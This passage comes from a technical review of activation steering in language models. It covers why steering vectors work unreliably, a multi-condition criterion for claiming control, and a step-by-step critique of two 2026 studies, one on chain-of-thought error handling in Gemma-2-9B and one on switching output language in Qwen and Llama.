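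Part of this unreliability comes from the form of the answer. Many vectors worked better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or for one option letter than for the other, although the training examples were balanced. Suppose a vector raises the margin for the behaviour by 0.1 and also raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 0.4. The margin then rises by 0.5 when the wanted answer is "Yes" and falls by 0.3 when it is "No". On a balanced test, the average effect is +0.1, but the margin falls on half of the questions. Correcting for the unsteered model's preference for "Yes" would not remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the margin. The bias accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

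Tan and colleagues also added instructions for or against the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

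The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77 with the original prompts), so the choice of behaviour and questions may matter more than the choice of model. Even for output language, which is among the easier things to steer, results depend on the setting. In two small models, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the directions that control language depend on the pair of languages, and that steering had little effect in the middle layers, while late layers were sensitive to it.

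### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict whether a vector will work. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets, but only from 29 to 43 per cent across kinds of prompt. The vectors built from different kinds of prompt were quite different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. If steering works badly for a behaviour, rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix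 it.

Across datasets, higher values of two measurements predicted larger average effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference of each training pair. The second is d′, the separation between the two groups of activations along the steering vector.

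A vector can be stable even when the examples used to build it disagree, so checking only its stability can miss how much they disagree. Braun and colleagues report that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary a lot, while those built from 200 or more are nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. In the earlier case, each pair's difference has a component of length 3 along a shared direction and an unrelated component of length 4, so its cosine with the shared direction is only 0.6. Averaging 250 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to 4/√250, or about 0.25, so two vectors built from separate sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 9/(9 + 0.064) = 0.993.

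A failed sign-shuffled test is least informative for vectors that score well on directional agreement, because the shuffled directions resemble those vectors most.

The finding about d′ need not conflict with the many accurate probes that steer badly, because Braun and colleagues measured separation along the vector they steered with, not along the best probe, and compared different behaviours rather than different directions for one behaviour. Good separation still doesn't guarantee control. Walsh and Barkett's mean difference separated new prompts but gave no evidence of controlling the wager. The two predictors also describe whole datasets, so a researcher can use them to avoid behaviours that are likely to steer poorly, but not to identify which questions will move the wrong way.

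*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer treatment of the same work, attributes the unreliability to a mismatch between a constant vector and behaviours that the network represents nonlinearly. Two other explanations also fit the data. The training examples may be poor, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, or one label may cover several separate behaviours, as Tan and colleagues suggest. Telling these three explanations apart would require experiments with better examples, narrower labels and nonlinear edits. The evidence so far comes from one steering method and multiple-choice margins, and the predictors were tested on a single model.

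### A criterion for control

In *Order Is Not Control*, Seneque and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often conflate. The first is structure that a training method or perturbation induces, such as an orderly arrangement of activations. The second is a measured response, which is a regular relation between an intervention and what the system then does. The third is control, which requires the response to be the desired one, with acceptable trade-offs.

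Their criterion compares outputs with and without the intervention under matched conditions, which means the same questions, model, decoding settings and rules for labelling answers. For a given input, let p be the probability of the target outcome with the intervention, dⱼ the amount of damage of kind j, and w the effort. The subscript 0 marks the same quantities for the baseline, and E is an average over a stated set of inputs. An intervention, or a rule for choosing interventions, has local control only if

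E[p − p₀] > 0

E[dⱼ − dⱼ₀] ≤ εⱼ for every kind of damage j

E[w − w₀] ≤ Ω

E[p − p₀] ≥ −η, averaged over the inputs that the baseline already gets right

The researcher chooses the limits ε, Ω and η. In the language-model experiments, damage includes harmful answers, evasions and answers in an invalid format, and effort includes the extra text that an intervention adds or causes.

The last condition detects failures that the first misses. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Steering corrects 30 of the 60 wrong answers and spoils 20 of the 40 right ones, so the model now answers 50 correctly. The first condition holds because the overall success rate rises by 0.1. But on the questions the model originally answered correctly, the success rate falls from 1 to 0.5, which few users would accept.

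The last condition is harder to check when the model samples its answers at random. If it has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, about 30 per cent of the questions it got right in one run will come out wrong in the next, even without an intervention. Researchers should therefore use one baseline run to select the questions the model already gets right, then compare its accuracy on those questions under the intervention with its accuracy on them in a second baseline run.

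The criterion is clearly better than a single average, but it is still lenient. Any gain above zero satisfies the first condition, and because all four conditions are averages, many harmless results can mask serious damage to one kind of question. A claim of reliable control should also state a minimum gain and a maximum share of inputs made worse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs get worse, a researcher needs to test about 300 randomly chosen inputs and find that none get worse.

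Seneque and colleagues describe this in terms borrowed from physics. They call decoding settings a "bath", a model with its extra training a "prepared medium", and a failure to respond "impedance". They don't claim to measure literal heat or energy, and the criterion uses only probabilities, costs and limits.

### What the experiments support

Almost all of their language-model evidence comes from changing prompts or adapters (small sets of additional trained weights), so it bears only indirectly on activation steering. One experiment instead altered the model's token scores as it generated 4,096 new continuations, but these changes did not clearly outperform random ones. The largest average gain in target outcomes, 5 percentage points, came from a prompt included as a control for effort.

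Measured responses are partly predictable. Across four model conditions, a predictor got the sign of each response component right about 73 per cent of the time. Guessing from how common each sign was would have scored 68 per cent, and a prediction made for the wrong intervention scored 65 per cent. So most of the accuracy doesn't depend on knowing which intervention took place. The gain over the base rate is about 5 points, and the paper's p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰ mainly because there are tens of thousands of components.

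More effort often made the results worse. The utility score rewards target outcomes and subtracts penalties for damage and effort. A rule that chose among prompts scored 0.91 with a small budget and 0.49 with a larger one, while a stronger, always-on prompt scored 0.32. The rate of damaging answers was zero, 11 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. Unless the score weights damage heavily, the extra damage explains only part of the fall in utility. The rest must come from lost target outcomes, other failures or the penalty for effort, so a reader needs the separate figures as well as the total.

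Another experiment reports them separately for one kind of prompt at two strengths. The table gives changes from the baseline in percentage points, except for effort, which is a token-based measure.

| Outcome | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target outcome | +7.8 | +3.1 |
| Damaging answers | −0.5 | −22.1 |
| Invalid format | +12.0 | +26.6 |
| Effort | +2.2 | +41.7 |

If a researcher allows invalid answers to rise by up to 15 points, the weaker prompt passes that part of the criterion and the stronger one fails. If the limit is 5 points, both fail. Someone who cares mostly about damaging answers might still prefer the stronger prompt. With such mixed results, a researcher who sets the limits after seeing the data can reach almost any verdict.

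Seneque and colleagues also identify 1,146 combinations of conditions, out of nearly 5,800, in which an intervention had a clean positive effect. In 706 others the effect changed sign, and in 2,587 the outcome hardly moved or was already at its limit. The clean cases were selected because they did well, which guarantees an average gain, so they need to be tested again on new outputs. When the researchers shuffled which action belonged to which result within each row, the score stayed at 87 per cent, and they accept that this control doesn't establish that the particular action mattered.

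The animal data are weaker. The same kind of sign prediction reached 72 per cent in the mouse premotor area that Li and colleagues silenced, 60 per cent in the worm *C. elegans* and 58 per cent in zebrafish larvae. Seneque and colleagues compare these figures with 50 per cent, which may be far too low a baseline, since the base rate alone gave 68 per cent in the language models. The worm and zebrafish experiments also measured neural responses, not control of behaviour. At most, these results support the claim that responses to perturbation have some regularity in brains as well. Seneque and colleagues themselves say the results do not show that they controlled an animal.

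### When the sequence of interventions matters

Two interventions that each pass a test alone may fail when combined, or may work in only one order. Order doesn't matter when both interventions add a vector to the same activation, but it can matter when one adds a vector and the other removes a direction. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 along a direction, removing that direction and then adding 3 along it leaves a coordinate of 3. Adding 3 first and then removing the direction leaves 0.

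Seneque and colleagues tested whether order also matters in prompts by applying pairs of instructions in both orders. The measured response differed in 75 to 83 per cent of tests. The target outcome mostly stayed the same, and the differences appeared in format, evasion, damage, length limits and effort. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the *same* order differ, since sampled text varies between runs. Still, researchers who plan to combine interventions have to test the combination in the order they will use.

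### Reading a state and changing it

If an intervention helps on some inputs and harms on others, the obvious remedy is to apply it selectively, which takes more than a steering vector. Seneque and colleagues divide the task into an observer that estimates the model's current state, a set of possible actions that includes doing nothing, a rule for choosing among them, and validation of the resulting outputs. A probe could serve as the observer and steering as one of the actions.

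Control engineers have long treated reading and changing a system as separate problems. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its sensor readings over time. It is controllable if the engineer can choose inputs that move the state from any value to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman set out both ideas around 1960.

A system with two numbers shows that neither property implies the other. At each step, x₁ keeps its value and x₂ takes the value that x₁ had before:

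x₁(t + 1) = x₁(t)

x₂(t + 1) = x₁(t)

Suppose the engineer can read and push only x₂. The first reading gives x₂'s starting value, and the second, after subtracting any push, gives x₁'s, so the system is observable. But a push on x₂ never reaches x₁, so the system isn't controllable. If the engineer can instead read and push only x₁, the system is controllable. The first push sets the value that x₂ will take next, and the second sets x₁, so the engineer can reach any final state. But the system isn't observable, because readings of x₁ never reveal x₂'s starting value.

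The standard mathematical tests for observability and controllability don't apply directly to language models, because the models are nonlinear and their users care about particular outputs rather than every internal number. The distinction between the two properties still applies, and a good probe is evidence of something like observability, not controllability.

Being able to steer a model to a particular output is also of limited use if finding the right intervention requires already having that output. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) searched for steering vectors that would make a language model produce one particular text. With larger models, the search found, for every text, a vector that reproduced at least 99 per cent of the tokens. Recovery was good even for strings of random tokens, though these were harder. But each search started from the target text, which someone who wants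 the right answer to a new question doesn't have. The study also found no guarantee that the vectors are useful for anything else.

Feedback, which means adjusting the push according to a measurement, can compensate for differences between inputs if the measured quantity is what determines the behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried a simple version. Instead of adding a fixed multiple of the direction v, they replaced h with

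h + (T − vᵀh)v

This sets the coordinate along v to a target T. If T is 7, an activation at 2 is increased by 5, and one at 6 by 1. With the best direction, the model followed the system prompt in at most 52.2 per cent of responses, compared with 53.0 per cent for ordinary addition. The adjustment mainly kept the text coherent at extreme strengths. Giving every input the same coordinate did not make the model follow the system prompt on every input, which suggests that much of the variation has other sources.

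Other researchers borrow more from control engineering. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) cites work on steering with a feedback controller and on planning perturbations with linear optimal control. These methods still require measuring the right quantity and modeling how the network responds to a perturbation.

### Choosing when to intervene

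How much would an imperfect observer help? In the case with margin changes of +0.5 and −0.5, suppose a classifier identifies both kinds of input with accuracy q, and the researcher steers only the inputs it marks as likely to improve. The average gain over all inputs is

0.6 × q × 0.5 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5q − 0.2

| Rule | Average change | Inputs pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Steer everything | +0.10 | 40% |
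| Steer selectively, q = 0.6 | +0.10 | 16% |
| Steer selectively, q = 0.8 | +0.20 | 8% |
| Steer selectively, q = 1 | +0.30 | 0% |

So even a mediocre classifier can cut the harm substantially without lowering the average gain. But the results from Seneque and colleagues suggest that even that may be hard to build.

One study tested a rule that estimated the model's state and then chose a prompt. Across 504 cases, the rule's average utility was −0.025, compared with −0.040 for never intervening. The state estimate was correct in only 80 cases. The rule gained an average of 0.18 in those cases, with a confidence interval that included zero, and lost an average of 0.02 in the other 424. Among cases where the output could readily change, the average gain was 0.63 in the 28 with a correct estimate and 0.06 in the other 180. This pattern suggests that the rule's main weakness is estimating the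 state. However, the cases whose state is easiest to estimate may also be the easiest to improve, so better estimates might not bring the same gain in other cases.

Another set of experiments covered 1,248 cases, each with eight to ten outputs under different conditions. In 253 of them, some action did better than making no change. Seneque and colleagues fitted a selection rule and tested it on 516 held-out cases, 104 of which had a better action available. The rule selected no change in all 516 cases, so it missed all 104. Its accuracy was still 80 per cent, because no action did better in the other 412 cases. In further experiments, the selected rules missed all 85 opportunities to improve on making no change.

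Some of these opportunities may be due to chance. An opportunity is a case where the best of several outputs turned out better than the baseline, which can happen by luck when outputs are random. Suppose one baseline output and eight others each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, whatever the prompt. The baseline fails and at least one of the others succeeds in 0.95 × (1 − 0.95⁸), or 32 per cent, of cases. That is more than the 20 per cent that Seneque and colleagues found, even though the prompts in this example make no difference. Their real success rates may be quite different, but the count alone can't show that useful actions existed. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the apparently best action and the baseline several times on each case and compare the new outputs.

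As with Raj's frozen settings, the rule's observer, actions and decision thresholds all have to be fixed before the final test. The natural comparisons are never intervening, always intervening, and intervening on the same number of randomly chosen inputs. A rule that beats the first two but not the third intervenes at a good rate but is no better than chance at selecting the inputs that need it.

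## Two published experiments judged step by step

Two experiments from 2026 show how these checks work together. Both start with something that researchers can read from a model's activations, and both test whether steering changes it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report that steering mostly failed to change how a model handles errors in its reasoning. *Steering the Language Axis* reports that steering switched the language a model writes in. The same seven questions apply to both:

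1. What did the researchers claim?
2. Which intervention did they use?
3. Did they test a range of doses and match them across conditions?
4. What did they compare the intervention with?
5. Which outcome did they measure?
6. Did they measure side effects and set limits on them?
7. Did they test new inputs?

Each question gets one of three marks: met, partly met or not reported.

### Errors in a chain of thought

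A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Jia and Mu tested whether the answer depends on this reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had answered correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. In one problem, they changed the number of apples someone buys from 3 to 7. The model can give the right total without using the 7 (bypass), correct the mistake (self-correction), or use the 7 and get the total wrong (error propagation).

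Errors propagated in 3.9 per cent of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Linear probes detected bypass with an AUROC of 0.85 and error propagation with an AUROC of 0.78. An early probe classified the three behaviours with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but only because the keyword rules used to label the examples revealed how the step had been altered. Accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent when a language model labelled the examples instead.

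Jia and Mu's main claim is that these behaviours are readable but "not reliably controllable under the additive interventions we tested". The claim names the method and doesn't rule out others, so it satisfies the first question. In an appendix, they go further and claim that activation perturbation can't shift the behaviour at all, which their experiments do not establish.

For the intervention, Jia and Mu took the weights of a logistic regression probe for error propagation at layer 21 of 42, scaled them to length 1, and added them during generation at strengths from −10 to +10. Probe weights are a doubtful choice for steering because they partly serve to cancel noise. Jia and Mu tried a mean-difference direction only in combination with other directions.

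They generated 11,556 continuations in four tests.

| Test | Continuations | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4,356 | 11 strengths at layer 21, 198 examples |
| Layer | 5,400 | Nine layers at −5, 0 and +5, 100 examples |
| Random directions | 1,200 | Four directions at −5, 0 and +5, 50 examples |
| Dataset | 600 | About 100 examples each from GSM8K and MMLU at −5, 0 and +5 |

The total overstates the evidence. In the strength and layer tests, the researchers steered along both the probe's direction and its opposite. Adding −5 times a vector is the same as adding +5 times its opposite, so half the runs repeat the other half. The layer and dataset tests also used mostly bypass examples, so they provide little evidence about the other two behaviours.

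The strength test had 66 examples of each behaviour. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

| Original behaviour | Probe direction, all strengths | Probe direction at +10 | Random direction at +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-correction | 0–3.0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Error propagation | 87.9–97.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |

The probe direction did no better than a random one. An earlier summary seemed to show a large effect, with the error rate rising from 5.3 to 30.3 per cent, because it pooled the three behaviours. Almost all the errors come from one group, so a sample with equal numbers of each behaviour has an error rate of about 31 per cent regardless of the steering.

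None of the 726 bypass runs became an error. Jia and Mu calculate from this that the true error rate is at most 0.41 per cent, but the runs use the same 66 examples at 11 strengths, one of which is zero. Zero errors in 66 examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to 4.4 per cent.

### Whether the push was strong enough

Jia and Mu give the strengths in raw units, whereas *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) use relative doses. Raw units are especially awkward for Gemma models, because *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the length of activations varies much more between inputs in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models.

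Some evidence suggests that a push of 10 was weak. The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* had an average length of 277 in the same model. Their length hardly predicted how well they worked, so a push need not be that long. But in the language experiment, effective pushes were 0.1 to 0.4 times as long as the activations. If changing the response to errors takes a push of similar relative length, 10 would be enough only if the activations were no longer than about 100. If they were longer, the flat response could be an activation plateau.

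Jia and Mu could have checked this with a positive control, such as a vector already known to change the same model's behaviour at these strengths. Luo and colleagues used language steering as their positive control. Measuring the off-target KL would also have shown whether the pushes had any effect on the model's output. Jia and Mu report no measure of side effects, so the answer to the sixth question is "not reported".

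### Moving eight directions at once

A single direction may be too few, so Jia and Mu also steered along two, four or eight directions together. They chose the directions in two ways and tested 11 strengths, for a total of 66 settings. Bypass examples still hardly changed. The largest effect was on error propagation, where eight directions derived from a probe changed the behaviour in 14 of 57 examples (24.6 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 37 per cent).

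This is weak evidence of control, for three reasons. The figure is the highest of 66, so it probably overstates the effect. In the strength test, 4 of the 66 examples were not errors at zero strength, so some examples change without steering. The push may also have been longer, since its length would be 10√8, or about 28, if the eight directions were perpendicular and each was added at full strength. Jia and Mu report no comparison with eight random directions. The effect appeared at the highest strength, which is another reason to test stronger pushes along the single direction.

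### What the null result leaves open

The outcome measure also limits the result. Bypass and self-correction both end in the right answer, so a change from one to the other doesn't affect the error rate. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed perfectly on which ones were error propagation, but they labelled as bypass 86 of the 119 classed as self-correction in the study. The steering test on self-correction therefore had few examples, and many of them may have had the wrong label. Jia and Mu say the test was underpowered and the question remains open.

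The error group has a similar problem. On BIG-Bench Hard, people found that 14 of 35 supposed errors were correct answers that the scoring program had misread. Steering can't correct an answer that was already right, so any such examples in the steering test would have made the behaviour look more resistant to steering than it was.

Given the null result, adding this probe direction at layer 21, at a length of up to 10, probably does not make Gemma-2-9B-Instruct follow more than a few per cent of the errors it would otherwise bypass. A greater length, the mean difference alone or another kind of edit could still have an effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that a linear direction can steer whether a model really uses a reasoning step. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) patched hidden states instead, and found that the written reasoning had almost no influence on the answers to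 many factual questions but a moderate influence on some logic problems (up to 0.56, where 1 would mean no bypass).

### Switching the output language

*Steering the Language Axis* claims that the direction separating two languages in a model's activations controls which language the model writes in. At its broadest, the claim covers decoder-only transformers in general, the usual design for chatbots. The experiments used two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so they support the claim much better for those two models than for decoder-only transformers in general.

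The study collected activations for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents, for English and Chinese and again for English and Spanish. At each layer, it took the top 150 PCA directions and kept the one that separated the two languages best. With d as that direction at length 1 and Δ as the average distance between the languages along it, steering changed the activation h to

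h + αΔd

A strength of 1 therefore moves an activation by the average distance between the languages. The study tested strengths from 0 to 30 and compared the direction with random directions of the same length. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output when the model was steered at layer 18 with a strength of 5.

| Intended change | No steering | Language direction | Random direction |
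|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

These differences are far too large for the size of the perturbation to explain. The comparison was less clear in Llama, where random directions also caused some switching in the late layers.

The study also removed the language direction by setting the activation's coordinate along it to its average over both languages. For Chinese prompts, doing this at Qwen's last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, while doing it in early and middle layers had no effect. One explanation is that later layers can restore the language from other information, but no layers follow the last one. Removing one direction often did not suppress Spanish, so the study acknowledges that language is partly encoded in several places.

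### Different layers for different languages

No single layer controlled language in every case.

| Model | Intended change | Layers where steering worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (24 layers) | English to Chinese | 17–23 |
| Qwen | English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Qwen | Spanish to English | 12–17 |
| Llama (16 layers) | English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 |
| Llama | English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 |

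At layer 12, Qwen was harder to switch from English to Chinese than from Chinese to English. The study suggests that the model moves from meaning to wording at this layer, but none of the experiments tests this. Steering another language pair would require a new search for the layer and strength.

Because these layers are late, the vector may simply make Chinese tokens more likely. The label bias that Yuan and Vlachos found also came from steering a late layer, and using PCA to find the vector did not prevent it. To test this, researchers could add a constant to the logit of every Chinese token and compare the resulting text with the steered text. If the results were the same, steering would still be a usable way to get Chinese output, but it would be poor evidence about how the model chooses a language. A simple bias is a less likely explanation for the Spanish results at layers 5 to 7,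 because many layers still have to process the change and the two languages share an alphabet.

### Where the text breaks down

Effective pushes within layers 17 to 23 of Qwen were about 0.1 to 0.4 times as long as the activations. Much larger pushes made the output collapse into repetition, and the last layer of each model was especially easy to disrupt. But whether the output collapses depends on the size of the push as well as the layer. Steering Qwen's last layer at a strength of only 0.5 gave 98.1 per cent Chinese characters with a repetition rate of 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 for one of the recommended settings at layer 17.

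The study measured only two side effects, repetition and token variety, and neither shows whether the meaning is preserved. Its own examples show that steering can change the meaning, despite the study's claim that the meaning is preserved. Without steering, Qwen generated the correct answer in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering towards English at layer 18, one of the settings presented as high quality, it generated the answer that he had never won it.

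The study also concludes that steering changes the language without affecting refusals. In its example, Llama refused to discuss a harmless Spanish sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes. Steering at layer 5 produced a refusal in English, but steering at layer 9 produced an English reply that asked for more context instead of refusing. So the choice of layer also affected whether Llama refused. A few examples can't show how often such changes happen. To show that steering preserves meaning, the study would need to test factual accuracy and refusal rates on many prompts.

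The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, so the directions worked on text from a new source. But the study chose its best layers and strengths using those same sentences and did not test the chosen settings on others.

### From results to claims

| Question | Jia and Mu | *Steering the Language Axis* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Met | Partly met |
| Intervention | Partly met | Met |
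| Dose | Partly met | Met |
| Comparison | Partly met | Partly met |
| Outcome | Partly met | Partly met |
| Side effects | Not reported | Partly met |
| New inputs | Partly met | Partly met |

Jia and Mu only partly meet the requirement for new inputs because their tests on separate datasets contained mostly bypass examples. The language study has stronger evidence, mainly because it used matched doses and found a very large difference from random directions in Qwen. Its evidence supports the claim that the intervention controls the output language in the tested settings, but not that it leaves the content intact.

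Other experiments show patterns not seen in either study. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but steered the model away from it. Liu perturbed neurons while a model sorted lists in ascending order. At most 17 per cent of outputs were descending lists, and up to 62 per cent were scrambled. The descending lists appeared almost only when the list began with its largest element.

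The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern supports, for the model, layer and doses tested.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts well, steers no better than random | Readable, not shown to control | Jia and Mu, single direction |
| Predicts well, steers the wrong way | Affects the behaviour, but the sign must come from an experiment | *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* |
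| Changes the behaviour, with no matched random comparison | The behaviour is sensitive to some perturbation of this kind | Jia and Mu, eight directions |
| Moves the margin, leaves the answer unchanged | Shifts a preference, does not control the choice | A margin that rises from −4 to −1 |
| Mostly scrambles the output | Disrupts the behaviour | Liu, sorting |
| Favours one label whether or not it is correct | Biases the output, does not repair the reasoning | Yuan and Vlachos |
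| Adding it works, removing it has no effect | Can cause the behaviour, not shown to be how the network produces it | Gemma-2's mean difference for refusal |
| Beats matched random directions, but other content changes | Controls the measured feature, with side effects still to be bounded | *Steering the Language Axis*, Qwen |
| A frozen setting works on new inputs, with side effects inside limits set in advance | Reliable control under the tested conditions | Neither study |
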